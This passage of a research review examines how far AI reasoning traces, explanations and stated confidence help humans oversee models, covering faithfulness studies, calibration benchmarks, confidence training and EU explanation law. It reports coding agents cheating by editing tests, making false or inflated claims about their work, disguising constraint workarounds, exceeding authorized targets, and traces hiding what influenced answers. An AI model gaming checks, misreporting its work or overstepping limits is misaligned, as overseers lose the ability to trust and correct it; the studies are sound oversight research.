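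Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, used a demanding definition throughout and made the experiment more like the work of agents, which get much of their information from files and searches instead of the user's message. Each test item raised a question, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and contained a clue to the user's preference. The clue appeared in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. It either stated the preference or left the model to infer it from material such as emails.

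Gema and colleagues took the answers that followed the preference and counted how often the model had stated in its reasoning trace that it was deciding to tailor the answer. All 15 models stated this less often when the clue came through a tool, by between 8 and 77 percentage points, and less often when they had to infer the preference. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap. A coding agent that reads a manager's opinion in a project file is in much the same position.

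Results for the leading commercial models are mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which a second model reads the trace and judges whether a planted change, such as a hint, influenced the answer. In one set of health questions, the planted material shifted GPT-6 Astra's answers, but the influence was hard to detect because the trace gave what the card calls "an independent-looking rationale". The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did better on this test, even when its traces were no longer than Astra's. In the same test, however, Astra's final answers cited the planted material more often than Sol's did, so the trace does not always reveal more about the influence than the final answer.

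*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviewed what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026 and found that none of the three reported a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Tests that use hints can reveal only one kind of unfaithfulness, in which the trace justifies an answer the model had already reached. A model might also need the extra computation that writing a trace gives it, even though the words don't describe that computation. To detect this, testers alter or remove steps and see whether performance suffers. Or a model might encode hidden information in its choice of words, in which case paraphrasing the trace should make its answers worse.

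*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, since every account of a decision leaves something out. The hint may have made the model consider option C more closely, and the steps it then wrote may have led it to that answer. This is a fair objection to calling such traces fabrications, but it is less reassuring to an overseer, because knowing about the hint would have led them to discount the answer.

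### What reasons predict

Hint tests also become less informative as models improve, because a model that ignores wrong hints produces no influenced answers to study. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore measured what explanations reveal instead of what they leave out. In one of their tasks, a model reads a patient's profile, decides whether the patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model, the predictor, reads about a slightly different patient and predicts what the first model will decide. It does this once without the explanation and once with it. If the explanation states the first model's real criteria, it should help. The measure is

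normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If a predictor's accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, it has eliminated nine of its 30 percentage points of error, which counts as a gain of 30%. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%. The results were similar when the predictors read reasoning traces instead of explanations written for users.

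A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves, contrary to the argument of Herrewijnen and colleagues. But the result may not require such knowledge, since a model explaining its own answer has the same habits of judgement that produced it.

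Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car run into four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue and explained that, with equal numbers on each side, it would avoid taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men.

An overseer can learn things from such explanations that a probability for a single case does not provide. For example, if the explanation is that the model put great weight on a patient's age, the overseer knows which other patients to look at again. But the experiment measured how well the explanations helped predict the model's decisions, not whether those decisions were right. The predictions also came from language models answering yes-or-no questions, so a busy person might gain less from the explanations.

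### Where the fault lies

Separate confidence figures for each requirement can narrow the search for a fault, and a specific reason can narrow it further. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who reported errors about missing database tables. The agent added calls to create the tables and wrote that this ensured they would exist before other parts of the program needed them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent then found that its routine discarded every block of database commands because each block began with a comment. The agent's reason was wrong, but anyone could have tested it by looking for the tables, whereas "90% confident" would not have told the user what to check.

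The hint experiments do not count against this use of reasons. A reviewer who reads the function that an agent blamed for the Open Library failure gets useful evidence about the patch, even if the agent's account of how it found the fault is false. Herrewijnen and colleagues similarly recommend that people evaluate a model's explanations as arguments, but they also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. That seems too strict for reasons that people can check, because a reviewer who has checked the code acts on what it does rather than on the agent's word.

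But a reason helps only if the reviewer can check it and does. A statement such as "I considered all the edge cases" gives them little to check, and a persuasive reason can lead people to accept a wrong answer without checking it. Reasons can also be true but selective. An agent might list three correct facts in favour of a patch and leave out the one that counts against it, and checking the three would not reveal the omission.

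False statements are common enough to make checking worthwhile. Yang and colleagues compared 435 reports by coding agents with the records of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim about the agent's actions or results in 162 of them (37%). They call such claims unfaithful, although the claims concern the agent's work and not only its reasoning. Gong and colleagues flagged far fewer pull requests, 1.7%, partly because they compared descriptions only with the code, whereas Yang and colleagues also checked what the agents said they had run, tested and established.

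Much of this checking can be automated. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim in a report with the record. Its F1 score, which balances missed problems against false alarms, was 93%, about 13 points higher than when they simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims. A program can thus refute a specific claim in a single case, which it cannot do with a stated probability.

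The errors also support the case for stated confidence. In a separate set of 339 problematic claims, all from cases where the user objected and the agent conceded, 69.3% overstated how well the task had gone. Claims of success, such as "the fix works," are the part of a report that a calibrated probability could best replace.

### Success by forbidden means

A probability is always about some proposition, and "90% confident" does not specify which one. For example, a coding agent can get a failing test to pass by correcting the code or by editing the test. Both methods might have a 90% chance of making the tests pass. The probability for editing the test would be much lower if the question were whether the code meets its specification, or whether the reviewer would allow the method.

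*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) put agents in roughly this position by giving them a test that contradicted the specification. Five models cheated, in 88% of the relevant runs, while the two Claude models followed the specification without being told to. In their reasoning, the agents rarely denied the contradiction, and they connected the shortcut with the risk of failing the evaluation. Someone who read that reasoning would have learned of the conflict, but someone who saw only a high and accurate probability of passing the tests would not. Still, a clearer instruction was the best remedy in this case. After the researchers added a sentence specifying whether the test or the specification should take priority, no model cheated or edited the test file in 280 runs, and in 279 of them the agent left the test failing and reported the conflict.

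Developers could ask an agent for more than one number. Suppose it gives a 90% chance that its patch meets the specification and a 60% chance that the reviewer would permit everything it did. The chance that both are true is then between 50% and 60%, well below the 90% for meeting the specification alone. The agent could also estimate the chance that the patch damages something else. But someone has to think of each question in advance, and the agent has to predict accurately what the reviewer would forbid. A plain description of what the agent did can reveal a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

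An agent's description of its work can also make a problem sound harmless. When GPT-6 Astra worked around a constraint in one of OpenAI's coding tests, it often described the workaround in its trace as normal code modularization, while GPT-5.6 Sol more openly described bypassing the constraint. A reviewer checking whether an agent stayed within its permissions therefore needs the record of commands and edits, and can use the agent's description as a guide to that record. Newer models may break such limits less often. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports a test with difficult or impossible tasks in which Sol, without production safeguards, went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time and Astra never did.

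### Grounds for challenging a refusal

Suppose a bank refuses someone a loan because its system puts their chance of repaying at 68%. The applicant can do little with that figure. If the bank says that the system counted two missed payments in March, the applicant can show that the payments were someone else's. The bank employee who oversees the system has to answer the applicant, and needs a source for the reasons.

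EU law already entitles many such applicants to an explanation. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. Where such decisions are made, Article 15(1)(h) lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The law firm Arthur Cox notes that the EU's Court of Justice read Article 22 broadly in its 2023 judgment on the credit agency SCHUFA, holding that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company draws strongly on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. So a company can owe someone an explanation even if it produced only a probability.

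In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court (CJEU) held that the explanation must enable the customer to understand and challenge the decision. Inventa's *Balancing access and trade secrets in automated credit-scoring* reports that the company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the customer's data. The company does not have to hand over the algorithm, and Data Protection Hub notes that where trade secrets prevent disclosure, the dispute can be examined in private. The Court also suggested that it could be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to what Mayne and colleagues tested.

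"Actually applied" comes close to a legal requirement of faithfulness. A checkable reason is useful to the reviewer wherever it came from, but that is not sufficient here. An applicant may have missed two payments, yet the system may have marked them down for their postcode. If a language model then wrote a convincing paragraph about the payments, it would mislead the applicant about what to challenge. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case where faithfulness has legal consequences.

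The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include those that assess loan applications (Euronews, 2025). Article 13 requires developers to make these systems transparent enough for the organizations using them to interpret the output, and to supply instructions that include the system's level of accuracy. Article 14 requires a design that lets human overseers understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, and override or stop it. Neither article requires the system to justify each output in words, so well-tested confidence figures could help a developer comply. Article 86 lets a person affected by a decision ask the organization for a clear explanation of the system's role in it and of the decision's main elements, which a percentage would not provide.

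The requirements in Articles 13 and 14 were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. That law came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Leaseurope, which represents the leasing industry, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives the same 2027 date for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring. The right to an explanation, in Article 86, is in a different chapter, so the postponement does not by itself determine when that right begins. The GDPR already applies, and a lender that automated its refusals and gave applicants only a percentage would probably be in breach of it.

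## How well language models state their own confidence

Premise 2 requires a language model to hold information about its own errors and to be able to report it. A model could hold the information but be unable to report it. Researchers can tell the two apart because they can estimate a model's confidence without asking the model for it.

### Four ways to obtain a confidence figure

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token, or small piece of text, that could come next. If a model answering a multiple-choice question gives "B" a probability of 0.8, a researcher can treat 0.8 as its confidence in B. For longer answers, researchers often average over the tokens. Token probabilities take almost no extra work to record, but many commercial providers don't release them. They also reflect uncertainty about wording as well as facts, since a model that strongly favors Paris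 as the answer may still split its probability between "Paris" and "The capital is Paris". Michael and colleagues encountered another problem with models that reason before they answer. Once the reasoning ends with "the answer should be C", the model gives C a probability close to 1, however doubtful the reasoning was.

Another method is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. If eight of ten answers match, the confidence is 80%. This works with any model, but it takes several times as much computation, and someone has to decide when two differently worded answers count as the same. It also can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time, like the repeated wrong patches in *Confident and Wrong*.

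Researchers who have access to a language model's internals can train a probe, a simple statistical model that predicts from the language model's activations whether an answer is right. Activations are the numbers the network computes as it processes text. Training a probe requires a set of questions with known answers.

Finally, one can ask the model how confident it is. The model can state its confidence before, with or after its answer, as a number or a phrase such as "almost certain". This takes little extra computation and works with any model. However, *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that models have only learned how people talk about their confidence, not how often those people are right.

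### From token probabilities to stated confidence

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of self-assessment to two papers from 2022. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues showed that models could sometimes evaluate their own answers. Their measures included P(True), the probability a model assigns to a proposed answer being true, and P(IK), the probability it assigns to knowing the answer. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin and colleagues showed that models could learn to state calibrated confidence.

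Token probabilities looked like the natural measure of confidence for pre-trained models, because pre-training teaches a model how often a text continues in a given way, which tends to make these probabilities well calibrated. After training on human feedback, a high token probability may partly reflect what raters like. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) compared token probabilities with stated confidence in models trained this way, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude. On three sets of factual questions, stated confidence was typically better calibrated, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was often about half that of token probabilities.

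Later studies mostly agree that stated confidence is better calibrated than token probabilities, but they differ on how much better. Michael and colleagues found that it was only slightly better calibrated for GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models, though the reasoning problem makes that comparison hard to interpret. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) tested three small models on mathematics. The ECE was at least 0.68 for token probabilities and between 0.15 and 0.36 for stated confidence.

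Better calibration does not guarantee better discrimination. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemma 3 27B on trivia. Token probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.71 for stated confidence. Recalibration can't fix a poor ranking, so token probabilities may still be useful where they are available.

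### Life expectancy as a test of confidence

In a preregistered study, for which they published their planned analyses in advance, Michael and colleagues found that language models averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy. These averages combine overconfidence on some tasks with underconfidence on others. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, where their average accuracy was 58.6%. All but the smallest model were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, which were easy for them. The models were also overconfident about a set of ready-made answers, only 52% of which were true.

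These tests differ in subject and format as well as in difficulty, so Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval, in which only the difficulty changes. LifeEval gives the model a person's sex and an age they have reached, then asks it to guess their age at death and state the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The task ranges from easy, such as guessing to within 20 years for a man who has reached 80, to very hard, such as guessing to within one year for a newborn.

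The true probability comes from the US Social Security Administration's life tables. For a guess of k years and a margin of r years, it is

sum over ages i from k − r to k + r of (chance of living to age i, given the age already reached) × (chance of dying at age i)

On these questions, researchers can compare each stated probability with the correct one. On ordinary questions, where an answer is simply right or wrong, they can judge calibration only over a batch. They can also calculate the best possible guess for these questions, which would be right 56.8% of the time on average. Most models' accuracy was within four percentage points of that, so bad guesses explain little of their miscalibration.

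For the one-year margin, average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year margin, average confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. The true probability therefore differed by 82 points between the hardest and easiest versions, but confidence differed by only 46. Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect and have long observed it in people. It arises whenever confidence changes with difficulty, but by too little. For the reviewer of patches, this means confidence is most likely to be inflated on difficult repairs, which are also the most likely to be wrong. Because confidence still rose with the true probability, the reviewer could use a record of past results to correct much of the error.

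The models differed greatly in how much they took difficulty into account. Claude Haiku 3 barely did, averaging 79.8% confidence with a success rate of 53.0%. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 53.4% confidence with a success rate of 53.8%, and its ECE was 0.025. The five models marketed as reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the six chat models, although their guesses were only slightly better. The correlation between stated confidence and the true probability averaged 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models. Reasoning may not be the cause of these differences, because several of the chat models were smaller or older, and all 11 models wrote out some steps before answering.

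LifeEval is an unusual task, and models may have seen the life tables in training. The models also date from 2024 and 2025.

### Frontier models in 2026

A newer test, *Confidence Bench* (2026), covers 15 models that were at or near the frontier in early 2026. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and kept them private so that no model could have trained on them. The questions were split evenly among four categories: spatial puzzles, precise calculations, recalling a specific word from a well-known book, and facts that a model could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. Each model chose one of four options and gave a probability from 0 to 100, with a reminder that 25 meant a guess.

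Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Guessing every answer and reporting 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367. Nearly all its confidence figures were either close to 25% or above 80%, and it was badly overconfident about spatial puzzles and quotations.

The paper's main finding is that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, is not the best calibrated. This is based on a difference between its Brier score and Claude Opus 4.6's that disappears when both are rounded to three decimals. The Brier score also measures accuracy as well as calibration, and Opus was underconfident in every category. Results on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions, are better evidence that the most accurate model is not always the best calibrated. On Scale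 AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) leaderboard for August 2025, the most accurate model answered 25.3% of questions correctly and had a calibration error of 50 points, while a model that answered 20.3% correctly had an error of 34 points.

Calibration errors on that exam reached 89 points, but its design makes models look worse calibrated than they are. The organizers accepted only questions that several leading models had failed. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model is 60% confident on each of 100 questions and gets 40 wrong. On an exam made up of only those 40, it would be 60% confident and get every question wrong. This distortion mainly affects the models that the organizers used for screening and others that make the same mistakes, and it should affect later models less.

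*Confidence Bench* also compares models with a human volunteer, whose stated confidence was more informative than Gemini's about which answers were right. The volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, had a Brier score of 0.105, from which ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the best models can match or exceed a person. But Brier scores also depend on accuracy, and the volunteer got only 70.5% of the questions right, compared with Gemini's 82.7%. If each had always stated their overall success rate as their confidence, the volunteer would have scored 0.208 and Gemini 0.143. The volunteer improved on that score by half and Gemini by just over a quarter. A single volunteer is little evidence about people in general.

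More reasoning helped up to a point. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at its low reasoning setting, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at the high one. This comparison isolates the effect of reasoning better than LifeEval's comparison of reasoning and chat models, because the underlying model was the same at all three settings.

### Asking compared with counting agreement

Two newer models did well on easier questions. In September 2026, Meyer and colleagues put 100 trivia questions to Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash and compared three signals: confidence stated with the answer, confidence stated in a second call that included the model's answer, and agreement with three further answers. They dropped one question because its correct answer was disputed.

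| Signal | DeepSeek Flash: AUROC | DeepSeek Flash: Brier score | Claude Sonnet 5: AUROC | Claude Sonnet 5: Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated with the answer | 0.956 | 0.042 | 0.937 | 0.049 |
| Stated afterwards | 0.920 | 0.132 | 0.959 | 0.061 |
| Agreement with three more answers | 0.765 | 0.057 | 0.790 | 0.148 |

Always stating the model's success rate would give a Brier score of 0.083 for DeepSeek and 0.074 for Sonnet. The confidence that each model gave with its answer scored better than this, so it was informative, and it took little extra computation. The confidence that DeepSeek gave later tended to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, but its Brier score was worse than the constant forecast's because it averaged 78% when 91% of the answers were right. A simple recalibration would probably fix that.

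These results are promising but imprecise, since DeepSeek made only nine errors and Sonnet eight. Mistakes in marking could easily have distorted them. The automatic marking at first rejected seven right answers, for instance because "Hazell" did not match "James Hazell", and each of these would have looked like a confident error.

Agreement did badly partly because the models repeated their mistakes. All three extra answers matched the original wrong answer in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. By contrast, Ghosh and colleagues found agreement more informative than stated confidence in small models. They used ten answers per question instead of three, which allows finer distinctions. Larger models may also be better at stating their confidence. Meyer and colleagues matched answers with the same kind of automatic rule that had caused the marking mistakes, so they may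 have underestimated agreement.

The wording of the request also affects the confidence a model states. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and asked for the confidence again in other words, or asked for the probability of being wrong and subtracted it from one. The stated confidence crossed the 80% line for between 4% and 9% of the answers. If a reviewer checks every patch below 80%, rewording the request could change whether several patches in a hundred get checked, even though the patches and the agent are the same. For DeepSeek, the wording is probably the cause of the changes, because the researchers had set it to answer with minimal randomness. They couldn't do the same for Sonnet, so some of its changes may have been chance.

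In a small test with longer text, DeepSeek wrote 100 claims about people's lives and stated its confidence in each. Its average confidence was 92% for claims that Wikipedia supported and 83% for those it contradicted. Wikipedia contradicted only five claims, four of which had confidence figures below 90%. Checking the claims with the lowest figures first would have helped a reader find errors sooner than by chance. However, a reader who took the 83% literally would have trusted the contradicted claims too much.

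### When models decline to answer

A model also expresses low confidence when it says it doesn't know the answer. The testing company Artificial Analysis measures this with factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. It defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, so a model can lower its rate by admitting ignorance instead of guessing.

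In September results from Artificial Analysis (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67.2%, the highest the company had measured and slightly above that of its predecessor, Fable 5. But it was also less likely to decline to answer. Of the questions it did not get right, it had tried to answer 72.6%, compared with 63.6% for Fable 5.

Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score on a revised version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026). The net score rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals. If it is simply the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, as its scale suggests, Carbon answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% incorrectly. Fable 5.1 answered 68% correctly and 22% incorrectly. An overseer who relied on a model's definite answers would therefore be right about 93% of the time with Carbon but only about 76%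 of the time with Fable, even though Fable answered more questions correctly.

Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Its net score was outside the top three, which implies that it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. A model may therefore achieve a low rate by refusing many questions. The rate also reflects a single cut-off, chosen by the developer, for how confident the model must be to answer. If the model stated a probability, a hospital and a quiz website could each choose their own cut-off.

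### How a model arrives at the number

Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether a model's stated confidence is related to how it processed the particular answer or only imitates how people talk. They did this by intervening in the activations of Gemma 3 27B. They showed the model a question and its own earlier answer, followed by a line break, instructions for rating its confidence, and the word "Confidence:". A language model processes text in order, so its activations at the line break reflect the question and the answer but not the request for a rating.

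The researchers took the activations at the line break from a question the model answered with low confidence and inserted them at the same place in a question it answered with high confidence. The stated confidence fell, although the text of the question and answer had not changed. There was no comparable fall when both questions had high confidence, or when the researchers swapped activations at the very next token instead. In another experiment, they blocked the final colon from drawing directly on the question and the answer, which made no more difference than a control intervention. The model therefore appears to assess its confidence while processing the answer, store that assessment just afterwards, and retrieve it later, rather than work it out from scratch when asked.

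This stored assessment is more than a copy of the token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations just after the answer explained 38%. The team found broadly the same pattern in a smaller model and in a reasoning model. These results count against the view that stated confidence is mere imitation. But they don't show that it is accurate, because a model could assess every answer and still be wrong about which ones are right.

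Miao and Ungar looked for that kind of failure in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They estimated each model's chance of solving a problem by having it try the problem 50 times. They then trained one probe to predict this success rate from the model's activations, and another to predict the model's stated confidence. In the model they illustrate, the first probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with the actual success rate. The model's activations therefore contained good information about its chances, even when nobody had asked about its confidence.

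Each probe corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activations. The cosine between the probes' directions stayed below 0.04, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means right angles. Miao and Ungar conclude that the models hold accurate information about their chances but fail to use it when they state their confidence. The researchers also adjusted the activations so that the stated figure would match the first probe's prediction, which cut the ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 in one model and from 0.351 to 0.033 in another.

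The evidence for a complete separation is weaker than the cosine suggests. Two signals can lie at right angles and still rise and fall together across questions if the activations tend to vary in both directions at once. The models were also much smaller than Gemma 3 27B, and they rated their chances before attempting a problem, whereas Gemma rated an answer it had already given. A model may well store a real assessment of its answer, as Kumaran and colleagues found, and that assessment may leave out much of what a probe could extract.

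Miao and Ungar also report that asking a model to solve a problem and rate its confidence in the same reply made the two directions point opposite ways, with a cosine of −0.63, which they call "reasoning contamination". However, their prompt told the model to state its confidence before solving the problem, and they recorded the activations before it had written anything. The result may show that the form of the request matters, but it doesn't show that reasoning spoils a confidence figure given afterwards.

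The stated confidence was also easy to change, which is more worrying for oversight. Miao and Ungar shifted one model's average confidence on mathematics problems from 23% to 99% by adding or subtracting a "confidence" direction. The model was only rating the problems, not solving them, so the change did not reflect any improvement in its answers.

### Higher confidence in fabrications

Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, gave 200 questions to four models with between 4 and 8 billion parameters and asked how confident they were in their answers. The models tended to state higher confidence in wrong answers than in correct ones. The AUROC was between 0.28 and 0.36, where 0.5 is chance. Reversing the ranking that scored 0.28 would give 0.72. Mason and Anand write that confidence was highest on plausible fabrications, such as a description of a syndrome whose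 name they had made up.

Small size alone does not explain the reversal, because the models that Ghosh and colleagues tested were no larger, and their stated confidence was nearly flat rather than reversed. Mason and Anand tested larger models, but only on a different signal, based on token probabilities. Timing alone does not explain the reversal either, since Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash also rated answers they had already given and ranked them well.

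The questions differ more, because half of the 200 had no correct answer and the right response was to decline. For those questions, it is unclear what a confidence figure refers to. A model that writes "no such treaty exists" might report 100% because it is sure of that statement, or 0% because it cannot describe the treaty. Mason and Anand do not explain how they scored the self-reports. For their other signals, they calculated how well each one separated answerable from unanswerable questions. If they did the same here, a model that correctly rejected the treaty with 100% confidence would have lowered the AUROC. If they instead separated right responses from wrong ones, a correct refusal marked 0% would have lowered it. Correct refusals must have been common, because the models responded correctly 75.8% of the time. Even if they got every answerable question right, they must have handled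 about half of the others correctly.

Larger models in *Confidence Bench* did better when they could not know the answer, usually reporting about 25% confidence. But they had four options and were reminded how likely a guess was to be right. The questions were also about real things, and none asked them to describe a syndrome that doesn't exist. The type of question and the ambiguity about what the confidence refers to therefore seem to best explain the conflict, though model size may contribute. Researchers could settle this by giving the same 200 questions to larger models and asking for the probability that the whole response is appropriate, including any refusal.

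Mason and Anand also argue that the problem is unavoidable for an overseer who sees only text. They imagine a question about a 2021 study by a Dr. Yamamoto. An honest model should answer if the study exists and decline if it doesn't. They are right that a model that sees only the question can't reliably do both, but their proof allows only those two responses. A model could also answer and report a 50% chance that the study exists, so the proof does not show that stated confidence must fail.

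Their other proof shows that if the supervisor lacks the resources to check an answer, a true answer and a plausible invention earn the same reward, so training gives the model no incentive to distinguish them. This limit applies wherever nobody ever discovers the truth. A software company is better placed because it eventually discovers many faulty patches. But some tasks may contain false premises, such as a bug report that attributes a fault to a function that doesn't exist. A reviewer could not tell from an agent's good record on ordinary repairs how far to trust its confidence on those tasks.

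## Whether calibration holds on new and harder tasks

An agent's record covers the kinds of task it has already done, but overseers most need its stated confidence on tasks that nobody has checked before. Premise 3 is that its confidence reports stay accurate on those tasks. Developers can train models to state their confidence more accurately, so the premise depends partly on how well that training carries over to unfamiliar tasks.

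### Rewarding accurate confidence

Ordinary reinforcement learning on checkable tasks pays 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a confident guess earns as much as a hesitant one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a penalty for inaccurate confidence. Under their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the model reasons, answers, analyses its own uncertainty and then states a confidence q. With y = 1 for a right answer and y = 0 for a wrong one,

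reward = y − (q − y)²

The term (q − y)² is the Brier penalty. A right answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.99, a wrong answer given with 90% confidence scores −0.81, and a wrong answer given with 10% confidence scores −0.01.

Suppose an answer has probability p of being right. The average of y is then p, and the average Brier penalty, as calculated earlier, is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Therefore

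expected reward = p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)²

Whatever answer the model gives, it maximizes its expected reward by reporting a confidence q equal to p, the answer's chance of being right. The expected reward is then p², which rises with p, so the model still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If the model reports honestly, an answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.36, and one with an 80% chance has an expected reward of 0.64.

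The reward for being right is essential because, with only the Brier penalty, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Under RLCR, doing this earns 0, which is less than an honest confidence report earns on average for any answer with some chance of being right.

Damani and colleagues show that some other strictly proper scores would again reward a model for being wrong on purpose. The logarithmic score, for instance, penalises a forecaster by −log of the probability they gave to what happened. If an answer has an even chance of being right, the penalty for an honest 50% report is 0.69, so the expected reward is 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. The model would do better to give an answer it knows is wrong and report 0% confidence, for a reward of 0. The Brier penalty avoids this because it cannot exceed 1.

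RLCR's formula rewards gains in accuracy unevenly. Raising the chance of success from 80% to 90% adds 0.17 to the expected reward, but raising it from 10% to 20% adds only 0.03. Ordinary training would add 0.10 in either case. RLCR may therefore do less to encourage progress on hard questions, unless the training algorithm rescales the rewards for each question.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which the researchers had removed. Ordinary training produced 63.0% accuracy, an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, the same as guessing. RLCR produced 62.1% accuracy, an ECE of 0.03 and an AUROC of 0.69. Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward, since telling the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its ECE only to 0.34.

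Other teams have found a larger loss of accuracy. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on science questions and got 65.8% accuracy with RLCR, compared with 74.5% from ordinary reinforcement learning. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, trained a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics. RLCR barely reduced accuracy on mathematics, but on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy was 42.8% instead of 59.9%. A developer who markets a coding agent by its success rate would be reluctant to accept a loss of that size.

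### Why confidence stays bunched

A model can lower its ECE without learning to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, and some RLCR training seems to have this effect. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, examined the confidence figures that three models gave before RLCR training. Fewer than 5% of the figures were below 50%, and the rest were concentrated on a few high values, whether the answers were right or wrong. When the researchers trained one model, Qwen3-8B, with RLCR, it shifted its figures between a few frequently used values, and its ECE fell but its AUROC did not improve.

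Wang and colleagues trace this to how reinforcement learning works. The model learns only from confidence figures it actually tries. If it almost never says 40%, it rarely finds out that 40% would have earned more. In a simplified version of training, the push towards or away from a given figure is

push = (probability of stating the figure) × (expected reward for that figure − average expected reward)

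Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, but states 95% confidence in 98 of every 100 attempts and 40% in the other two. The average penalty for stating 95% is higher than for stating 40% by (0.95 − 0.40)², or 0.3025. The push towards 40% is only 0.02 × 0.98 × 0.3025, or about 0.006. If the model had stated each figure half the time, the push would have been about 0.076, nearly 13 times as strong.

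The bunching limits how far confidence can fall on harder tasks. After RLCR, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Michael and colleagues found the same hard-easy effect in models without this training.

The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning, which gets the model used to stating a wide range of figures. For each question, the researchers collect 50 of the model's own responses and give each response a target confidence:

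target = ½ × (share of the 50 responses that were right) + ½ × (1 if this response was right, 0 if wrong)

If the model gets a question right 30 times out of 50, its right responses have a confidence target of 80% and its wrong ones 30%. The average target still matches the 60% success rate, but the model also learns to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Because 61% of the raw targets were exactly 0% or 100%, the researchers select an equal number of examples for each target value. They train the model to imitate the confidence in all responses, but the reasoning only in right ones.

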